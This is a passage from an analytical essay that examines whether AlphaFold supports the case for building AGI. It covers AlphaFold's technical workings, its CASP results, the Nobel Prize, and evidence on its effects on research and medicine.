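Premise 3 is close to DeepMind's founding idea. In an opinion article for Fortune, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote that the "immense promise" of AGI was that people could use it to understand the world and to "help us solve some of society's greatest challenges". Hassabis told Fortune in 2026 that he expects a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, but only if AI is "done right". He also expects human experts to keep supplying the hypotheses for the next decade or so, while AI makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient.

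Hassabis comes close to denying premise 4. He said at Stanford that, ideally, the best researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, and it might have arrived ten years later. Meanwhile, they would have used parts of the work to build specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds", and cure diseases with them. So he thinks narrow AI could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI, including some medical ones.

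He could still make a weaker claim, that only some of the benefits need general systems. He told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that current AI systems lack the creativity to do it. If so, a program that can only search for answers to questions people have already asked may not be able to explain the nature of time or consciousness.

Google DeepMind has been moving towards general systems. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which follows a Financial Times report from the summer of 2026, says the laboratory had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects over the previous year. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific work, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give every project one concrete goal, but that it had "evolved". The laboratory now also builds systems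 on Gemini to help scientists with many kinds of problem and eventually to automate parts of research. This looks like a bet on premise 3. It is weaker evidence that the laboratory believes premise 4, since some of the AlphaFold researchers went to specialised work on enzymes, fusion and genomics. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* also gives a simpler reason for the breakup: AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do, and researchers elsewhere were already taking it further.

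Hassabis accepts part of premise 5. He said at Stanford that he would be "much more worried" about disease, energy and climate if he didn't think something like AI was on the way. He evidently believes the benefits are worth a good deal of risk. But he does not claim that companies are now building AGI in the right way. He told the same audience that conditions were far from ideal, with companies and countries racing each other and anyone who spends less time on safety gaining an advantage.

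Hassabis has even used AlphaFold to make this complaint. In April 2026 he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that, if the choice had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that" (Clubic, *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA*). Mallaby gives a consistent account, in which every laboratory had to build a competitor once ChatGPT had succeeded, and Hassabis had much less freedom to choose a project like protein folding. Citing AlphaFold in support of premise 5 therefore means using a result from before the chatbot race to justify building AGI during it. Hassabis mostly relies on other reasons for carrying on, chiefly that AGI is coming anyway and that careful people should be among those who build it.

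## What AlphaFold does and why it won a Nobel Prize

People who cite AlphaFold as evidence that AGI will benefit humanity are relying on a particular technical result. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind contest, where it predicted most of the protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. It was a very large advance, but biochemists could not learn everything they want to know about proteins from it.

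### The prediction problem

Biochemists had good reason to think that they could work out a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids alone. Christian Anfinsen had found that an unfolded protein folds back into its original shape, a finding that won him the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But no program could try every possible shape. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the scientific background to the 2024 prize, puts the number at about 10⁴⁷ even for a short chain of 100 amino acids.

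One approach was to simulate the physics by calculating the forces on every atom and moving the atoms a tiny step at a time. This worked for very small proteins, and in 2010 one team simulated several of them for milliseconds and saw them fold correctly. But the simulations took so much computing that nobody could expect to do the same for larger proteins in the foreseeable future. Other researchers looked for shortcuts in the structures and sequences that biologists had already collected.

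### The CASP contests

Researchers also needed a fair way to test their methods, because it is easy to write a program that reproduces structures its makers have already seen. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, but have not made public. They give competitors only the amino acid sequences. Competitors usually have three weeks to send in their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental structures.

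The 2020 contest, CASP14, drew 97 research groups from 19 countries, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The organisers choose difficult proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a newly solved structure picked at random would, on average, be easier to predict than most in the contest.

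CASP's main measure of accuracy is a score called GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, they calculate the percentage of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 60% of the atoms were within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score would be 87.

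A score above 50 usually means the program got the chain's overall fold right. The organisers consider a prediction competitive with experiment when it scores above about 90. They don't expect 100, because experimental structures contain errors too.

### How mutations reveal which parts touch

The most useful shortcut came from evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein because their genes have mutated since they shared an ancestor, but the versions usually have nearly the same shape. In a multiple sequence alignment, researchers write the versions' sequences one under another so that matching positions line up. The pattern of differences contains clues to the shape.

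Suppose that four species have these amino acids at three positions in a protein (the protein is invented, but the chemistry is real):

| Species | Position 5 | Position 20 | Position 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lysine (+) | leucine | aspartate (−) |
| B | lysine (+) | valine | aspartate (−) |
| C | glutamate (−) | leucine | arginine (+) |
| D | glutamate (−) | valine | arginine (+) |

In species A, the positive charge at position 5 attracts the negative charge at position 48, which helps hold the protein together. If a mutation replaced the lysine with glutamate, the two negative charges would repel each other and the protein would be less stable. A second mutation, from aspartate to arginine, would restore the attraction with the charges reversed. Organisms with both mutations or neither would therefore tend to do better than those with only one.

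A researcher who knows nothing about the protein's shape can find this pattern by counting. Half of the species have lysine at position 5, and half have aspartate at position 48. If the two positions varied independently, about a quarter of the species would have both, but half of them do. Position 20 shows no such link, since leucine and valine appear equally often with lysine and with glutamate. Positions 5 and 48 therefore probably touch. Because 42 amino acids separate them, the chain must bend back on itself to bring them together. Given enough of these contacts, a program can compute the fold.

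Four species would be far too few in practice, because C and D might have inherited both changes from one ancestor. Even with many sequences, positions that don't touch can vary together. If position 5 touches position 48, and position 48 touches position 90, then 5 and 90 will tend to vary together too. In 1994, researchers proposed using correlated mutations to find contacts, but for many years their statistical methods could not separate direct links from indirect ones.

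Kryshtafovych and colleagues and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences both describe what happened next. In this table, "contact accuracy" is the share of a method's most confident long-range contact predictions that were correct.

| CASP year | Best contact accuracy | Best structure scores on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 20% | below 40 |
| 2016 | just under 50% | below 40 |
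| 2018 | about 70% | about 60 |
| 2020 | about 70% | about 85 to 90 |

Better statistics accounted for most of the improvement in 2016. DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold 1. It used a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition, because a map of the distances between all pairs of amino acids resembles an image. For each pair, the network estimated the probability of each possible distance. A separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain to fit these estimates as closely as possible. AlphaFold 1 won, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues say its methods were "very clearly and directly built on" ideas from earlier competitors.

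Between 2018 and 2020, contact accuracy hardly changed while the predicted structures became far more accurate. This suggests that the second improvement came less from better contact predictions than from a better way of turning the evidence into a structure.

### AlphaFold 2, step by step

DeepMind redesigned the whole network for 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens from a protein's sequence, with no separate procedure for building the chain.

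The program starts by searching large databases for related sequences and aligning them with the user's sequence. It can also use known structures of related proteins as templates, but it often does well without them.

The network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein, like the small table above. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each entry is a list of numbers that the network learns to use. The numbers in the pair table gradually come to describe where each amino acid lies in relation to every other.

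A part of the network called the Evoformer improves both tables together. It uses attention, the method behind today's language models. When the network updates an entry, it calculates how relevant other entries are and gives the relevant ones more weight. In the invented protein above, the linked mutations at positions 5 and 48 would strengthen the evidence in the pair table that those positions are close. The pair table in turn influences which positions the network compares in the alignment. AlphaFold 1 used statistics that researchers designed to measure correlated mutations, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned which patterns in the alignment matter.

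The Evoformer also has to produce a pair table that could describe a real object. If position 5 is 6 Å from position 48, and position 48 is 7 Å from position 90, then positions 5 and 90 can be at most 13 Å apart. The network therefore updates its entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third, so that the distances among any three positions tend to become consistent. It has 48 successive Evoformer blocks, each of which refines the tables further.

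The structure module then builds the shape. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle and starts with all the triangles at one point, facing the same way. It moves and turns them in several rounds, guided by the pair table. Neighbours in a real chain are joined, but the module lets the triangles move independently during these rounds so that it can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects any impossible bonds, which makes the model chemically sensible but no more accurate.

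AlphaFold 2 then feeds its answer back into the network and repeats the process, a step called recycling. Jumper and colleagues studied how predictions developed over four passes through the 48 blocks. One protein had the right shape after the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a difficult coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging the main parts of the structure almost to the end.

AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match an experimental structure. When Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold's average scores with the actual accuracy of its predictions for 10,795 protein chains, the correlation was 0.76 (1 would be perfect). The scores let a biologist trust the well-predicted core of a protein while ignoring a doubtful loop at the edge. They apply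 only to the protein's shape, so a high score doesn't confirm a biologist's hypothesis about what the protein does.

### The results of 2020

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. On about two-thirds of the targets, AlphaFold 2 reached the level the organisers regard as competitive with experiment. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a typical error in backbone position of 0.96 Å, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

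David Baker of the University of Washington, who later shared the Nobel Prize, led the second-place team. CASP ranks teams by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above or below the average for that target. CASP's *TS Analysis* adds these up over 92 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold as units) and gives AlphaFold 2 a score of 244.0 and Baker's group 90.8. AlphaFold 2 therefore averaged about 2.7 standard deviations above the average per domain, and Baker's group about one. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that in 2018 AlphaFold 1 led by 52.8 to 36.6 on the hardest category of targets.

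The gap was so large that the assessors were suspicious. They knew the entrant only as group 427 when one of them, Nick Grishin, told a meeting that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". But cheating would have been hard because the contest used unpublished structures, and AlphaFold 2 later did well on proteins from outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that experimenters had published after its training data ended and that had no close match in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å for whole chains, which are harder to get right than single domains.

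Some of the remaining disagreements between AlphaFold 2's predictions and experiment probably came from the experiments. Experimenters often crystallise proteins to study them, and a crystal can push parts of a protein out of their natural position. An assessor looked at 105 amino acids where good predictions differed from the crystal structure and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. For another protein, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the published structure did.

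Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the problem was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins", where "ordered" means having a stable shape. Some scientists objected to calling this a solution to protein folding, because a real protein folds without using the sequences of related proteins, and AlphaFold 2 does not explain how the chain gets from a loose string to its final shape. The objection fairly describes what science has left to do, but CASP tested only whether programs could predict the final shape. AlphaFold 2 also relied less on related sequences than earlier methods did, and it could sometimes produce an accurate structure from a single sequence.

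It is harder to say what the network learned. The Academy thinks it probably learned something close to the energy rules that make some arrangements of atoms more stable than others. It cannot simply have matched new proteins to old ones, because the possible arrangements vastly outnumber those in any database. A later experiment in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* gives the Academy's view some support, since AlphaFold could pick out the most accurate of many candidate structures without any information about related sequences. But at CASP14, it also correctly predicted the shape of the sites where proteins bind zinc, even though its calculation included no zinc. A purely physical model should have struggled without the zinc. AlphaFold 2 seems to have learned general regularities of known protein structures, only some of which physicists would recognise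 as laws.

### What AlphaFold 3 added

AlphaFold 2 mainly predicts the shapes of proteins on their own, without the drugs and other molecules that attach to them. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 to predict their combined structures. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how it models proteins together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions (charged atoms such as zinc).

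AlphaFold 2's rigid triangles suit amino acids but not molecules in general, so AlphaFold 3 works with individual atoms and uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. The researchers moved the atoms in known structures by random amounts and trained the network to recover the original positions. The network learns the details of chemical bonds from small shifts and the overall arrangement from large ones. To make a prediction, it starts with atoms in random positions and moves them into place over many steps. AlphaFold 3 also does much less processing of the alignment of related sequences. A simpler component, the Pairformer, replaces the Evoformer and works mainly on the pair table.

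Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of small molecules attached to proteins. They counted a prediction as a success if the small molecule's atoms were less than 2 Å from their true positions on average. AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though Vina was given the protein's solved structure. AlphaFold 3 also beat the specialised programs they compared it with at predicting how proteins bind to DNA and RNA. On RNA alone, it did worse than the best entry produced with help from human experts.

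### Static shapes, disorder and mutations

Neither program shows how a protein moves. Both were trained on experimental structures, which are mostly snapshots, and they usually predict just one. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs act on, has an open shape on its own and a closed one when certain molecules attach to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without them. Rerunning the program from different random starting positions gives several predictions, but they don't reproduce the range of shapes the protein takes in a cell. This matters for drug design because a drug may need to fit a shape that the protein has only part of the time.

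Many proteins also have disordered regions, stretches of the chain with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually shows these as long, loose ribbons that look obviously unreliable, but AlphaFold 3 can show them with a compact structure that isn't real. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold predictions with loose ribbons to the training data. The confidence scores for false structure are usually very low, so a careful user will probably notice it, but a picture without the scores can be quite misleading.

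Other proteins get their shape from the proteins they bind to. One of AlphaFold 2's worst results at CASP14 was for part of a bacterium's flagellum, the tail it swims with. This part has 52 protein subunits, which fit together so closely that part of one can take the matching place in its neighbour. The organisers did not tell competitors how the subunits fit together, so no program had a fair chance. AlphaFold 3 can model groups of proteins, although it sometimes makes whole chains overlap, which is physically impossible.

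Many diseases begin with a mutation that changes one amino acid, so doctors and biologists want to know which changes do harm. AlphaFold is poorly suited to predicting this. Changing one letter of the sequence leaves the related sequences unchanged, so the program often predicts almost the same shape. That prediction may be correct, because a mutation can damage a protein without changing its shape much, for example by making it less stable or by removing an atom it needs for a chemical reaction. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the structure most likely to appear in a database of experimental results, and that structure gives little information about stability or function. DeepMind has a separate project on genetic mutations.

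AlphaFold 3's results are less convincing for molecules unlike those it learned from. For the test on 428 structures, Abramson and colleagues trained a version of the program only on older structures, so the answers were not in its training data. But they did not remove test cases that closely resembled the training examples. When they applied such a filter to a different test, of molecules chemically bonded to proteins, only five groups of cases were left, which is too few to show much. They also found that predictions were less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. A good average on familiar chemistry could therefore hide poor results for new compounds on little-studied targets, and drug designers often need predictions for such cases. In its own work, Isomorphic Labs has since replaced AlphaFold 3 with IsoDDE, its proprietary drug design engine.

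AlphaFold 3 also makes chemical mistakes. It got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases in the small-molecule test. This can matter a great deal in medicine because mirror-image molecules often have different effects in the body. Predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets improved when the researchers ran the program 1,000 times and picked the prediction with the highest confidence score, but this takes far more computing than a normal prediction.

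### What AlphaFold's success rested on

AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results for decades, so DeepMind did not have to collect most of the data. Public money paid for most of the research behind those results. The archive held about 200,000 structures by 2024, and the Academy says the prize-winning work "would not have been possible" without them. In *Starting at Go*, the cell biologist Rothman (2023) gave the same credit when Hassabis and Jumper won a Lasker Award, a leading American prize for medical research.

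Even so, the archive had large gaps. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) estimated that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Jumper and colleagues added training data by having an early version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and experimental structures, which made it considerably more accurate.

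AlphaFold 2 also depended on sequences, which are much cheaper to obtain than structures. One of its databases contains 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater that nobody has grown in a laboratory. When the researchers removed this database and another like it, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The program was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein, while having more than about 100 made little further difference.

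The researchers also had a clear target. They knew the right structure for each training example, so they could calculate the network's error and adjust the network automatically. CASP, which the US National Institutes of Health helped pay for, gave them an outside test that made it hard to fool themselves about their results.

Training AlphaFold took less computing power than one might expect. Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for AI, for about a week and then four more days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours. That figure covers training one network once, but the finished system used five, as well as the earlier one that produced the extra training data. DeepMind must also have used a good deal of computing power on designs it abandoned. Once trained, the program could predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute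 on a single graphics processor, not counting the search for related sequences.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues were unsure whether a university group could have afforded the computing. They were more confident that DeepMind benefited from its expertise in deep learning and from having a larger team than most academic groups. Its competitors together probably had far more people and computers, but they were spread across many rival groups. By 2020 several of these groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1. DeepMind was evidently well ahead of them with AlphaFold 2, but within months of CASP14 Baker's group reported results close to AlphaFold 2's, using a similar design.

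### What the Nobel committee rewarded

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction" (press release, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024). Hassabis and Jumper therefore each received a quarter of the prize.

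Baker worked on the reverse of DeepMind's problem, starting with a shape and looking for a sequence that would fold into it. His breakthrough came in 2003, seven years before DeepMind existed, with Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids whose fold nobody had found in nature. His group designed it with Rosetta, a program that assembled fragments of known structures and used physical rules to judge the results. The headline of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Nobel Prize in chemistry honors 3 scientists who used AI* (2024) described all three winners as having used AI to design proteins, but Top7 did not depend on modern AI, and Hassabis and Jumper won for predicting protein structures.

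The committee honoured Hassabis and Jumper for scientific reasons. Its background document says that AlphaFold 2 solved the structure prediction problem for single-chain proteins, with a backbone error of about 1 Å. The committee calls the program "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence", and praises the design of the network and the release of the code, which let other scientists test the program. It also mentions the database of more than 200 million predicted structures. AlphaFold 3 had come out five months before the announcement, but neither document discusses it, so the prize is not a judgement on the version most relevant to drugs.

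The Academy makes one claim about humanity in its press release, which is that being able to predict protein structures and design new proteins "confers the greatest benefit to humankind". Alfred Nobel used much the same words in his will to say who should receive his prizes, so the Academy is saying that the work meets his condition. Its examples of what researchers can do with AlphaFold 2 are to understand antibiotic resistance better and to make images of enzymes that break down plastic. These are useful steps in research, but the Academy does not claim that AlphaFold has cured a patient or led to an approved medicine, and a chemistry prize does not require either.

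The committee judged a narrow AI system that had learned from decades of laboratory results and passed a demanding test. The prize is strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 was an important scientific achievement. The committee did not consider AGI, and it expressed no view on whether more general systems would bring similar benefits or whether companies should build them.

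## What AlphaFold has changed in research and medicine

AlphaFold has changed how many biologists work. Millions of people have used its predictions, and since 2021 researchers have paid more attention to proteins whose shapes were previously unknown. Its effect on medicine is much harder to find, and nobody has yet traced an approved drug to it. Both effects matter for the first premise of the argument from AlphaFold, which is that the program has brought large benefits to science and will bring them to medicine.

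### The free database and the release terms

In July 2021, DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). Biologists can look up a protein there without running the program. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the database began with about 360,000 structures from 21 organisms, including humans, and grew to 214 million in 2022. DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons, and very long protein chains because they took too much computing.

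By March 2026 the AlphaFold database had more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. *AlphaFold*, a 2025 review of the program's first five years by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, reported that when the total was about three million, more than a million users were in low- and middle-income countries. These figures show how widely the predictions have spread, but a student who looked up one protein counts the same as a laboratory that relies on the database every day. The database now also includes complexes, which are groups of proteins that work together. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that the first batch concentrated on 20 well-studied species and on bacteria that the World Health Organization considers a priority.

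DeepMind placed more restrictions on AlphaFold 3, the version that predicts how drugs attach to proteins, than on AlphaFold 2. Anyone, including a drug company, may use AlphaFold 2 and its database commercially. When AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, outside researchers could use it only through a website, the AlphaFold Server, and only for non-commercial work. DeepMind released the code that November, again for non-commercial use, and academics had to apply for the trained network. DeepMind reserved commercial use for itself and Isomorphic Labs. Researchers had still made more than 8 million predictions with the server by late 2025.

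### How experiments changed

Structural biologists kept doing experiments after AlphaFold's release, which suggests that its predictions are not a full substitute for experiments. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) counted 61,638 protein structures that experimenters deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins. The rate after the release was the same as before, or slightly higher. Experimenters weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the structures from the end of the period rested on data they had collected after the release.

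Hill and Stein offer two explanations. Specialists may prefer to continue the work they trained for, even where it adds little. But experiments can also provide information that a standard prediction doesn't, such as the shape a protein takes when a particular drug is attached. Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still found them valuable.

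AlphaFold has changed how experimenters determine protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and record the pattern the rays make. They then work out which structure would produce that pattern. The easiest way, called molecular replacement, is to start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. Before 2021, this was difficult when no similar protein had a known structure. By early 2024, researchers who used molecular replacement in such cases started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time, compared with about 10% of the time when a similar structure was known.

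Researchers also chose different proteins to study after AlphaFold 2 was released. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examined 245,396 structures and grouped proteins with similar sequences into families. Before the release, the share of work on families with no solved structure was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the earlier trend.

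The timing alone doesn't show that AlphaFold was responsible, since laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic and other AI programs for proteins were appearing. The decline stopped mainly for proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions and not for those with low-confidence ones, which is stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues also found no change in trend among papers that did not cite AlphaFold. That is weaker evidence, because researchers studying unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use AlphaFold, so excluding papers that cite it removes much of the work on those proteins.

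Hill and Stein found a similar shift among biologists who use structures but don't solve them. They took 546,646 proteins from a curated database and compared those that had an experimental structure in July 2021, about 8% of the total, with those that did not. AlphaFold's predictions gave biologists little new information about the first group but a great deal about the second. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, papers on the second group should have increased faster.

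Papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, which makes the comparison more credible. But it measures only the difference between the groups, so it can't show how much of the work was additional and how much was diverted from familiar proteins. The unsolved proteins also started from a low base, since the solved ones had attracted at least nine times as many papers each.

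Neither paper names a funder in its acknowledgements, and neither had been peer reviewed when it appeared. Both found a shift towards neglected proteins, using different data and methods, so this shift is probably the best-supported effect of AlphaFold on science.

### Fertilisation and the cholesterol protein

The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of the egg, was essential, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had linked to reproduction. This led Pauli's team to a hypothesis they might not otherwise have thought of, that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and that the group recognises Bouncer. They needed laboratory work to find out whether this was true, so they tested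 it in experiments and published the results in *Cell* in 2024.

AlphaFold also helped researchers determine the structure of apoB100, the main protein in LDL, or "bad cholesterol", after decades of failed attempts. The protein is an enormous chain that wraps around a particle of fat. The researchers photographed frozen LDL particles with an electron microscope, but the images were not sharp enough to show every atom, so they used AlphaFold 2's predictions to work out how the chain fitted into them. They found that it forms a kind of cage around the fat.

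Hassabis and colleagues say the apoB100 structure gives drug companies the detail they need to design new heart treatments. The structure may help, but doctors have prescribed statins to lower LDL since the 1980s, long before anyone knew it. These two examples are also among the best from millions of users, so they show what AlphaFold can contribute but not how often it does.

### The study that Google DeepMind funded

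*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) is the most detailed study of AlphaFold's users. It comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. Google DeepMind supported the work financially and its staff commented on it, although the lab says it kept control of the methods and conclusions. Hassabis and colleagues call the study "an independent analysis".

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed researchers and laboratories from 2018 to early 2025. They counted someone as building on AlphaFold 2 from the first time that person cited its main papers or work that descended from them. They then compared the change in each person's output after that point with the change for structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations. They made the same comparison for people who built on other highly cited advances, some of which used AI.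 The table gives the differences for AlphaFold 2.

| Outcome | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures deposited | +45% | +27% |
| First structures of particular proteins | +49% | +44% |
| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations to their papers | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Citations in patents | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations in clinical articles | no clear difference | no clear difference |

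The figures for experimental structures stand out because researchers who took up the other advances mostly did not deposit many more. They should have done so if the increase among AlphaFold users only reflected energetic researchers who adopt every new tool early and would have done well anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson still do not claim that AlphaFold caused the increase. A biologist who has just solved a structure is also likely to cite AlphaFold in the paper that reports it, so the first citation may mark a productive period that was already under way.

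If AlphaFold's users are a minority, a 45% increase can be reconciled with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures barely changed. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold 2. Even if AlphaFold had caused a 45% increase in those structures, it would have raised the overall total by only about 7%. A rise of that size could easily go unnoticed amid the field's normal fluctuations.

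AlphaFold users published only slightly more papers, and publication counts were the only outcome for which the groups' trends may already have differed before AlphaFold. The users' advantage in patents was mostly similar to that of people who had adopted other new methods in the field.

### What the headline figures count

Hassabis and colleagues write that more than 200,000 papers have "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". Most of those papers do not cite AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found 40,808 papers that cite it directly and estimated that 68% of these, or about 28,000, use it as a method. The rest of the 200,000 use a method from a paper that cites AlphaFold, or from a paper linked to it by a chain of citations. A paper could therefore be counted for borrowing a laboratory technique from a paper that used AlphaFold for something else. The estimate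 also relies on software that classifies the purpose of each citation, and these classifications were available for only about 36% of the papers.

Hassabis and colleagues also say that over 30% of research related to AlphaFold aims to understand disease, but they don't explain how they counted. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson looked for the disease terms that a medical library attaches to papers, and found them on 9.4% of the papers that cite AlphaFold directly and 14.8% of those that cite it indirectly. Among papers that directly cite older, non-AI methods of protein prediction, the figure was 28.6%. The low shares for AlphaFold make the 30% figure doubtful as a measure of medical research, but they are no criticism of AlphaFold, since it is a tool for basic biology.

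Hassabis and colleagues correctly say that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as similar papers to be cited in a clinical article. They leave out that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no such increase for the researchers and laboratories who use AlphaFold. Clinical citations are also rare. The 40,808 papers that cite AlphaFold directly had received 287 citations from clinical articles, or about one for every 140 papers. This count treats any study that involves patients or their samples as a clinical article. Such a study may cite a protein paper only as background, so a citation doesn't mean that AlphaFold led to a treatment.

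### The "billion years" of doctoral work

Hassabis has often said that AlphaFold did the equivalent of about a billion years of doctoral research. The calculation is simple. A doctoral student might take five years to determine one structure, and AlphaFold predicted 200 million, so

200,000,000 structures × 5 years = 1,000,000,000 years.

In their 2025 review, Hassabis and colleagues used the more cautious figure of "hundreds of millions of years", which the same calculation gives if each structure takes one or two years.

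The figure of a billion years is a fair illustration of AlphaFold's speed, but it measures time saved only if people would otherwise have determined all 200 million structures by experiment. They would not have come close, since structural biologists have solved only about 130,000 different proteins since the 1970s. At the roughly $100,000 per experiment that Hill and Stein cite, the whole set would have cost $20 trillion. Most of the 200 million are proteins that few people will ever study. Even in Hill and Stein's curated sample of about half a million, only 14% were the subject of any paper between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers reporting structures. If every one of those roughly 77,000 proteins had needed a five-year project, the total would be about 380,000 years, less than 0.05% of a billion.

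A better count would start with work that people did and ask how much longer it would have taken without AlphaFold. Hill and Stein's figures allow a rough estimate for one use, as a starting model in crystallography:

- Their sample contains about 8,500 experimental structures a year, and nearly 75% of them came from crystallography.
- About 90% of the crystallographers used molecular replacement, and about 90% of those reported their starting model.
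- Since the release, about 9% of these starting models have come from AlphaFold.

Multiplying these gives about 460 structures a year. If AlphaFold saved a full year of work on each, which is only a guess, it would save 460 years of work annually. The true figure must be higher, because researchers also use AlphaFold alongside electron microscopes, and to plan experiments and come up with ideas. But even if it were a hundred times higher, saving a billion years of work would take more than 20,000 years.

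Time saved is also a poor measure of some of the most valuable uses. Pauli's team might never have tested Tmem81 without AlphaFold's prediction. If so, AlphaFold led to the project rather than speeding it up. A more useful measure for such discoveries would be how many scientists made because of AlphaFold and how important they were, but nobody has a reliable count.

### Whether structure is what slows drugs down

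A protein's structure can be very useful in designing a drug. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers found that HIV could not produce infectious particles without an enzyme called a protease. Others determined the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists used that structure to design molecules that fit into the enzyme and block it. The United States approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995. The structure helped so much because biologists already knew that blocking this protein would stop the virus.

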